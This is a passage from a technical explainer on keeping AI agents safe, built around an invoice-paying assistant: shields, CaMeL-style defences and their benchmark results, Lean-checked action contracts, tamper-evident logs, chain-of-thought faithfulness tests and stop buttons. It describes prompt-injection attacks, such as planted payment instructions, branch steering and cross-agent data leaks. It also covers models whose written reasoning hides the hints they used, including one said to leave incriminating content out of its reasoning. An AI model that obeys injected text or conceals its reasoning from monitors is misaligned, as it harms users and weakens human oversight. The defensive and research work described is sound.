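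Simplex protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller, so the backup and the decision module must still be trusted. Building a backup and proving in advance that it is safe can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the machine runs. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general idea of repeatedly calculating a safe path ahead so that the system can always switch to the latest one.

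Shielding applies a similar method to prevent some of the errors in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines an action as safe only if it leads to a safe state, and a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids disaster forever, whatever the surroundings do. To find these states, a procedure can start with all the states in which nothing bad has happened and remove each one where every available action might lead outside the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the procedure repeats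 the step until nothing changes. For example, if a one-way corridor ends in a pit, the procedure removes the last square, then the one before it, and so on back to the entrance. The shield blocks the entrance because a robot that enters cannot turn around.

Computing a shield requires a model of everything the environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates this model automatically for small grid worlds, including one where the agent may slip off a cliff into lava, and computes the shield once, before training. Nobody has a comparable model of a firm's suppliers, and a shield built from a wrong model may allow an action that leads to disaster.

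AI agents can also get into situations where refusing isn't enough. Suppose the firm lets an agent rent computers for £60 an hour, within a budget of £1,000, and the computers take ten minutes to shut down. Blocking further rentals doesn't stop the ones already running. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this case by requiring, at every moment,

bill so far + hourly charge × hours needed to shut down ≤ budget.

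This reserves £10 for the shutdown. If the controller checks the bill only every ten minutes, it must reserve another £10, so it has to start shutting down once the bill passes £980.

### Controlling where data can go

The limits on payments apply whatever the assistant's reason for paying. But many of the worst accidents with agents begin with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues presented a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Soon afterwards, Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen very little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years, and that CaMeL finally offered some. CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to split an agent into two language models, one that plans and one that reads.

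Suppose the owner types "pay the repair company's latest invoice if it fits the order". CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which sees descriptions of the available tools but none of the firm's emails. The planning model writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
email = latest_email("repair company")
form  = reader(email, "amount and order number")
order = find_order(form.order_number)
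if form.amount <= order.remaining:
    pay("repair company", form.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which fills in the form but has no tools. The interpreter labels each value with its origin, and any value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an amount from an email but require the payee to come from the owner. If the call fails the check, the interpreter can block it or, according to TechSpot, ask the user to confirm.

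The sentence "also pay £4,000 to this account" in the invoice can't add a line to the program, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The invoice assistant's fixed design gives much the same protection, because the reader has no tools and the developers chose the steps. CaMeL extends this protection to requests that nobody planned for.

The hidden sentence may still make the reader return the wrong amount. It can also affect which of the program's existing branches runs, which researchers call branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that click through websites, where an attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already says to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement.

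### What CaMeL gains and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, messages and travel bookings, sometimes with malicious instructions planted in the data. *ConfGuard* cites a result in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. The developers of a rival system carried out that rerun with an adapted version of CaMeL, and the adaptation may explain part of the gap, but the two results suggest that CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on the setup.

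Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, compared it directly with undefended agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent in charge that delegates work to the others. They also built an extended version, Multi-CaMeL, that protects messages between agents. For each model and design, they made 949 attempts to hijack the system, with these success rates:

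| Language model | Undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones adapted to the model may succeed. CaMeL's protection against new steps in the plan doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

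On a second benchmark, of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Part of the drop comes from having to write the whole plan before seeing any data. The plan depends, for example, on what form a tool's output will take, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to the tool descriptions. The drop is likely to be larger on tasks that require an agent to change its plan partway through. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more dynamic tasks, every tested defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

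The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the table all used the same route. In one demonstration, the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge never showed the database text to its own planning model, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model added the email to the outside address. The system leaked the data even though each agent followed its own rules. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

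Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policies work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests with and without the policies. Without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In two other tests without policy checks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop that would carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker full control.

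Several newer systems try to keep the protection without the fixed plan. *SecureClaw* lets the agent choose one step at a time. In its developers' test, it completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, and 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a programming language's type system to restrict where data can go. It also lets the agent work step by step, but completes about as many tasks as CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* claims near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for a system called RANDORI, which would be a big improvement if other teams can reproduce it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language, because Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove strong guarantees about data flow.

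### Making the agent prove each action

In all these systems, somebody has to write rules that permit safe actions and block unsafe ones. That can be difficult even when the goal is simple. Suppose a family gives an agent €2,000 to book three nights in hotels. A limit of €600 a night would keep the agent within budget, but would also stop it from spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the others, for a total of €1,900.

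Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the family state only the conditions that must remain true, and that the agent prove before each action that the action will keep them true. In their example, the family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that lets it commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee. The agent runs in a sealed environment and can act only through the Airlock.

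With each request, the agent supplies a proof in Lean. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, using the contract and models of what each tool can do. The agent must prove that in every situation that fits what it can see and satisfies the contract, the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows also satisfies the contract. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, the agent could "prove" that an action is safe by choosing one that the model doesn't cover. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

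In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the first answer, which it has recorded. Later, an injected email tells the agent to send the passport to a fake visa office, and this request fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the injection. Between requests, it runs its own control routine, which can wait, correct the situation or end the contract, much like the backup controller in Simplex.

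The agent has to find the proof, and the Airlock only has to check it, which is easier. This allows contracts to contain rules that no program could decide by itself in every case. A daily payment limit gains little from this, because the monitor can check with one addition that the total plus the new amount is within the limit.

The main theorem requires seven assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only true statements.
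2. The models of the tools cover everything the tools might do, including halfway through an action.
3. The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between requests.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. Its records remain a correct description of the world.
6. If the records satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended.
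7. The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock.

Under these assumptions, the family's protection holds at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent tries. The Airlock releases the fee only if the agent has done the job, and it starts to close the contract by the deadline. The agent doesn't have to be honest or competent for the theorem to hold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job. The fifth and sixth assumptions are probably the hardest to establish. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy it by booking a useless trip.

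Ciliberto and colleagues have published definitions and proofs that Lean can check, along with an implementation whose performance they have not yet measured. It is not yet known whether agents can produce the proofs in time, whether people can write contracts that express what they intend, or how many resources the system requires. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract.

### Which rules can code check?

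*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules by the information a monitor needs to check them. Some rules depend only on the current action, such as the rule that the payee must be on the register. Others depend on what happened earlier, such as the daily limit or a rule against paying the same invoice twice. Some also depend on timing, such as a rule that the owner's approval expires after a week. A program can check all of these, and with CaMeL's labels it can also check where a piece of data came from and where it may go. When a monitor blocks an action, it can pass the decision to a person.

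Ordinary code can't enforce rules about the meaning of free text. A monitor can make sure that the query writer emails only the supplier whose invoice didn't match, and at most once a day, but it can't tell whether the email is honest. Code could check a claim that a delivery never arrived against the delivery records only if the query writer entered the claim in a form field. Rules about where data may go have the same limit. In one AgentDojo test, an attacker plants praise for a hotel in the reviews of another. An agent can quote those reviews to the user without breaking any of these rules, and the user may still book the wrong hotel. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four separate systems fail in much the same cases, and takes this as a sign that the whole approach is limited.

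Good judgement is no easier to check. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict is treated as true. In their example, a model like this rates hotels. The Airlock can then guarantee that every hotel has a rating of at least 7, but it can't guarantee that the hotels are good, and a hotel could write its description to impress the model.

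Harm that builds up slowly is hard to catch when each action is acceptable on its own. Suppose the assistant sends £4,900 to the same registered supplier on each of 20 working days, for work that nobody ordered. Every payment passes the monitor, and the firm loses £98,000. A monthly limit for each supplier would have stopped most of this, as would a rule that the monitor must see a purchase order, but somebody has to think of these rules in advance. The assistant could also pay honest bills so late that the firm's best suppliers stop offering the firm credit, and the owner would struggle to say which payment the monitor should have handled differently.

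## Can the system's record show why it acted?

When the repair company rings to say that the firm has paid £4,800 for a £480 job, the owner will want to know why. She could mean any of three things:

- *Which data and modules led to the payment?* The reader put £4,800 on the form, the matching code found room for it in order 1172, and the payment module paid.
- *What reason did a module give?* The reader may have written "the total due is £4,800" before it filled in the form.
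- *What happened inside the reader?* Some computation turned a photograph of "£480" and a smudge into "4800".

Conjecture promised systems that would "show you how they work, in language you can read and follow". A modular design can come close to this for the path data takes through the system. It helps much less with the reasons language models give, and hardly at all with the computation inside those models.

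### Following the data

A trace of the payment might look like this:

| Module | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Photograph of the invoice | £4,800, order 1172 |
| Matching code | The form; order 1172, with £5,000 left | Match |
| Payment module | The form; the match; a registered payee; nothing paid yet today | Instruction to pay £4,800 |

Anyone who compares the photograph with the form can see that the reader made the mistake. The trace is good evidence because it comes from the code that carries data between the modules, not from the language models. Its entries are correct records of that data even if the reader misreads the invoice.

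The record can show why the system acted only if every exchange goes through the recording code. If the reader and the query writer could both edit a shared file of notes, one could influence the other without leaving an entry. The entries also have to contain everything each module received. For a language model, that means the whole prompt, the photograph, the model's version and its settings, because nobody could repeat the step from a summary such as "read the repair invoice". The payment module also has to save its entry before it contacts the bank, as it does with the day's total.

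Nobody should be able to rewrite the record unnoticed either. A common method is to give each entry a short code that depends on its contents and on the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, and H is a function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Someone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later code, which changes the latest one. If the accountant copies the latest code each evening and keeps it where the assistant can't reach it, she can detect the change but can't undo it.

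A trace shows what happened and in what order, but it doesn't necessarily show what caused what. Suppose the payment module has the bug from the earlier example and pays whether or not there is a match. Its trace for this invoice would look the same as the one above. To test for this, the developers can rerun the module in a test environment, changing "match" to "mismatch" and keeping the other inputs the same. If it still pays, the match didn't cause the payment. They can also change £4,800 to £480 on the form and confirm that the module pays £480. Since these modules are ordinary code, each rerun gives a definite answer.

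The developers can rerun the reader too. If they covered the smudge and the reader entered £480 every time, when it had entered £4,800 every time before, they would know that the smudge caused the error. They still wouldn't know why the reader took this smudge for a zero when it had ignored a similar one the week before, so they couldn't predict which smudge it will misread next. They would also need several runs, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. They couldn't do any runs if the provider had withdrawn that version of the model.

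The owner can also use the interfaces to rule out some possible causes of the payment, because a module can't act on information that never reached it. If the reader receives only one invoice at a time, the repair company's friendly covering letter can't have influenced the amount. She can be sure of this without understanding how the reader works. If she had used an end-to-end assistant with access to the whole inbox, she couldn't rule out any email.

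### Testing stated reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the firm could store this "chain of thought" in the trace. The trace would then reliably show what the reader wrote, but that text might not faithfully explain the reader's answer. Researchers can't read the model's computation to compare it with the text, so they introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

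Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". The models' answers shifted towards the suggested answer or "A", but their reasoning justified those answers on other grounds. In 2025 a team at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged a hint in the prompt 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so a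 detailed explanation isn't in itself a sign of faithfulness. When training led a model to rely on the hints more, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then ran similar tests on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended heavily on the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

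These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and thinks the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Even within the study, the result depends on the scoring method. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning was rated faithful 97.3 per cent of the time under one method and 53.9 per cent under another. The first method counted phrases such as "the professor believes", while the second used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two can disagree because a chain of thought can mention the professor but still present the answer as independently reached.

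The firm would lose most of the evidence if it stored only the final answers and not the reasoning. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

In all these tests the hint was part of the question, whereas an invoice reaches the reader as a document that other software passes on. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for advice on a related matter, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same text arrived either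 in the user's message or as the output of a tool.

Their main measure combines two rates. If a proportion *f* of answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records a decision to do so in a proportion *v* of those, then the preference goes into the answer without such a record in

u = f(1 − v)

of all cases. For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this for 40 per cent of them, u is 30 per cent. For every model, u was higher when the information came through a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. The reasoning was least likely to record the decision when raw material came through a tool, which is how an invoice arrives. The test was about opinions and not amounts of money, so it is only indirect evidence about the reader.

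As a remedy, Gema and colleagues asked models to name the source of everything they relied on. The gap between how informative the reasoning was about tools and about user messages narrowed for seven models but widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less informative about user messages.

They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. Given one transcript whose answer followed a planted preference and one whose answer didn't, GPT-5.6-Luna would rank them correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The reasoning contributed only one or two points of this when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable improvement when it came through a tool. (A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points in every setting.)

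OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

Some researchers think that hint tests make stated reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might check the professor's answer first and then find a sound argument for it, and the written argument would then be part of the real cause. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right. So the reasoning may be more informative about a complicated fraud than about a slight bias towards one supplier.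 In 2025, Martin Tutek and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use hints. It makes the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and then checks whether the answer changes.

The owner can still check the reader's stated reasons. If the reader wrote "the total due is £4,800", she can look at the photograph and see that it isn't. But she can't treat the absence of other reasons as evidence that nothing else influenced the amount.

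### Answering the parts separately

A modular design could improve on this if smaller questions leave less room for hidden influences. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer a question such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first, the model reasoned in a single chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same prompt. In the third, it also wrote subquestions, but answered each in a fresh prompt without the original question and then combined the answers.

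The researchers used two main tests of faithfulness. In one, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably hadn't depended on the reasoning. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how much accuracy fell. The reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a large fall meant that something unstated was influencing the answers.

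| | Single chain of thought | Subquestions in one prompt | Subquestions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column shows that dividing up the question isn't enough. When all the subquestions were in one prompt, the user's suggestion did more damage than in an ordinary chain of thought. It did much less damage when the model answered subquestions such as "When did The Shins form?" in prompts without the suggestion. Some influence remained because the model saw the original question again when it combined the answers.

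Separate prompts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the rest of the conversation. Accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than when the model saw worked examples and answered without any reasoning. With another kind of bias, in which every worked example had the answer "A", the three methods did about equally well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, on four sets of questions, so the size of the benefit may be quite different for current models.

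Later experiments have used the same separation for other purposes, such as the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, which measured accuracy rather than faithfulness. Other researchers have tried to train models to reason more faithfully. Young cites one project that narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning, while Anthropic's 2025 team found that rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off.

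A more thorough approach is to have the language model translate the question into a program and let ordinary code run it. Young describes a 2023 system, Faithful CoT, that does this. The program is a faithful account of how the system got from the translated question to the answer, because running it produced the answer. A language model still does the translation, and the method doesn't suit questions that nobody can express as a program.

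### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a trained network with two parts. The first predicts concepts that people have named, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented the design in 2020, using knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model predicted concepts such as bone spurs and used them to judge how severe the patient's arthritis was.

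Suppose the firm adds a module like this to hold back suspicious invoices. It scores three concepts from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight, and holds the invoice if the total is above 0.6:

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar layout | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Urgent wording | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The total is 0.67, so the module holds the invoice, and the table shows exactly how it reached that decision. If the bookkeeper checks and finds that the bank details haven't changed, she can set that score to zero. The total then falls to 0.22 and the invoice goes through. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts this way significantly improved accuracy on both their tasks. Before any corrections, the models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

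A score may reflect more than its name suggests, though. Suppose training rewarded the module for good decisions, and large companies rarely send fraudulent invoices. The module may learn to give their invoices a low score for "urgent wording" however urgent they sound. A genuine invoice from a large company with new bank details might then score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.53, and go through. If the bookkeeper notices "pay immediately" in capitals and corrects the last score to 1, the total rises to 0.71, and the module holds a genuine bill. Her correction was right about the wording, but it removed the information the score carried about the size of the company. Researchers use the term "leakage" for a score carrying information that its name doesn't cover.

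Leakage can happen even if training doesn't reward the first part for the final decision. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model two scores, for how much an image looked like a 4 and how much it looked like a 5, and had it decide whether the digit was odd or even. It did much better than chance even when none of the images showed a 4 or a 5, because the exact scores also carried information about the other digits. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces the problem, since three yes-or-no scores can form only eight combinations. But rounding also discards uncertainty, such as a 0.5 for a layout that is only slightly unusual.

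The invoice assistant already has a bottleneck of this kind, because the matching code receives only the fields on the form. Much less can leak through this one, because people wrote the matching code and it treats the amount as a number. If the bookkeeper changes £4,800 to £480, the assistant pays £480. A trained module in the same place might have learned to treat "£480.00" and "£480" differently. The bottleneck doesn't explain how the reader arrived at its entries in either case.

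### Reading the computation

Explaining that requires working out what the numbers inside the network do. In an ordinary language model, each neuron has many connections and takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train models that are easier to understand by forcing most of the connections to zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand connections remained.

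The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the team deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

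One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, based on the mark that opened it. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from one place in the text to another, uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The model then writes the matching mark.

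A good explanation should also predict mistakes. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging over the text so far. Roughly, two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two opening brackets among 40 symbols give only 0.05, so a long list inside another list looks like a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would get long lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The invoice firm would like to be able to predict mistakes caused by smudges in the same way.

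But the firm can't expect it soon. The team read only three of the circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the models readable, and they think such networks will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They see more promise in training a sparse model to imitate an existing model on a narrow but important range of tasks.

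Results on twenty hand-picked tasks are weak evidence of how much of a whole model people could understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled the remaining connections in one of OpenAI's sparse models. They set each one to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the connection matters. They then tested each rule on new text. About 15 per cent of the connections had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. These rules explain only when a connection matters, not what it contributes. Most behaviour also depends on many connections at once, so having rules for 15 per cent of the connections does not mean that 15 per cent of the model's behaviour is explained.

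In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of a full-sized model, Claude. The method, called the Jacobian lens, identifies internal patterns that the model is ready to express in words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" appears in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns play a causal part in such tasks, so reading them could reveal a reasoning step that the written chain of thought leaves out.

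When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Claude doesn't need the J-space for fluent speech, correct grammar or simple facts, so most of what it does doesn't involve the J-space. According to a summary by Apolo, the J-space accounts for just a few per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. That figure doesn't measure its share of behaviour, and a small signal can decide an important answer. If the reader had reasoned that the repair company usually charges thousands, the J-space might show it, but if it simply mistook a smudge for a zero, the error may well lie in the automatic processing that the J-space doesn't cover.

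### Refusals that come with a cause

One could build a decision module that can't stop without recording why, instead of explaining a network after the fact. Amornbunchornvej (2026) proposes a small architecture of this kind in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*. The module receives a situation as a list of numbers and compares it with a set of "regimes", each of which can represent certain patterns in some of the numbers. The residual is the part of the list that the applicable regimes can't represent. The module acts only if the residual is small and the actions that those regimes permit don't conflict.

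Suppose three numbers describe each invoice: how well the amount fits the order, how well the payee fits the register, and how unusual the payment terms are. The regime for ordinary invoices can represent any values of the first two, but it can't represent unusual terms. An invoice with the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 therefore leaves a residual of 0.7. If the limit is 0.5, the module can't pay yet. It tries to extend the regime, and keeps the extension only if doing so shortens the description of the residual by more than the extension takes to store. If that fails, the module stops and reports the payment terms as the cause.

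The module can stop for two other reasons. A regime may forbid any action, and then the record names that regime. Or the module may run out of attempts, for example because a fraud regime calls for declining a payment while a customer-service regime calls for approving it, and then the record names the conflict. An ordinary confidence score might be low in all three cases, but each needs a different response. The firm would have to teach the module about the new terms in the first case, leave the prohibition alone in the second, and settle the conflict itself in the third.

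Amornbunchornvej proves that the module always finishes after a limited number of steps, with exactly one outcome and a record of its cause. This holds because every retry adds one to a counter with a fixed maximum, and every other path ends in an action or a recorded stop. The proof assumes that each step is deterministic and takes a limited amount of work.

The theorem guarantees that a cause is recorded, but not that the numbers describe the world correctly. The design doesn't specify how a photograph becomes a list of numbers. If a language model does that job and reads £480 as £4,800, the amount fits the order and nothing conflicts, so the module pays and the record shows no error.

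Amornbunchornvej supports the architecture with worked examples but no experiments, so nobody knows how well it would work on a large task. One difficulty is that permissions depend on which combination of regimes applies, and twenty regimes have more than a million possible combinations, although a designer would need to set permissions only for those that can occur. Another is that the module may learn new patterns that nobody has named, and a refusal that cites "direction 47" would not mean much to a bookkeeper.

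These difficulties are small for a decision with a few well-understood inputs, and the firm wouldn't need the whole architecture. With a few more lines, the matching code could give the reason for each refusal, such as "no such order", "currency missing" or "order exhausted", instead of just "mismatch". Doing the same for the query writer would be harder, because someone would first have to find a list of numbers that captures what makes a letter to a supplier tactful.

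## How would people intervene, and how well would it work?

The firm's bookkeeper could have saved the £4,320 only by stepping in after the reader wrote £4,800 on the form and before the bank sent the money. In the assistant as designed, that gap lasts a few seconds and nobody is watching. For an intervention to work, a person has to notice the error in time, and the system has to stop without doing new damage.

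### Before, during and after a run

Conjecture's roadmap lists three times when a person can step in. She can review the code before it runs, monitor it and pause it while it runs, or study the trace afterwards. For the invoice assistant, they compare like this:

| Time of review | What she sees | What she can change | What she can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Code, prompts, settings, register of payees | All of these | Nothing has happened yet |
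| During the run | The current invoice, the form, the payment about to go out | The form, and whether the payment or the whole run goes ahead | Payments and emails already sent |
| After the run | The full trace | How the next run will work | Everything the run did outside the firm |

Reviewing the code before it runs is the safest option, but the bookkeeper can't see invoices that haven't arrived yet. She might notice that the payment module ignores the result of the match, but she couldn't know that a smudge on an invoice will make the system read £480 as £4,800.

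While the assistant is running, she can compare the photograph with the form, correct the amount and let the payment go ahead. Correcting a score in a concept bottleneck model works the same way. But somebody has to tell her which invoice to look at. Conjecture wanted its programming language to include a command that inspects the recent trace and, if something seems to have gone wrong, pauses the program until a person has looked. If a language model does the inspecting, the firm adds another learned module with its own error rate.

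Afterwards, she can ask the repair company to return the money, and it probably will. A fraudster won't.

### Stopping and undoing

A stop button should act on ordinary code, because a language model may misinterpret the bookkeeper if she types "stop" to it. The developers can have the button set a switch in the payment monitor, which checks it before every payment. If the button must take the monitor's lock before setting the switch, then once the button lights up, the bookkeeper knows that the monitor has finished any payment it had begun and won't begin another. She also needs a cruder method, such as cancelling the assistant's access at the bank, in case the monitor freezes while holding the lock.

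Saved states can undo part of a run, as Ltac's "try" command does in a proof. If the assistant saves its work before each step, after a misreading it has to repeat only that step and the ones after it. But this restores only the data inside the program, and it can make things worse. If the assistant has paid out £4,800 today and the developers restore this morning's state, including a daily total of zero, the monitor will allow another £5,000, so £9,800 can leave the account in one day. The developers have to leave the total and the list of paid invoices out of any rollback.

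Irreversible actions may be rare in general. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimates that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the run. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where programmers usually keep old versions of their files. An invoice assistant is different because its main job is to make payments.

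The firm can make a payment reversible for a while by delaying it. An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to react + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

Suppose the bookkeeper checks the payments once an hour and needs five minutes to look into a suspicious one. In the worst case, she presses the button 65 minutes after the error. If the bank sends money within seconds, she is more than an hour late. If the monitor holds every payment for two hours before it instructs the bank, she has 55 minutes to spare. A supplier who expects payment within thirty days won't mind the delay, but an agent that trades shares could hardly wait that long.

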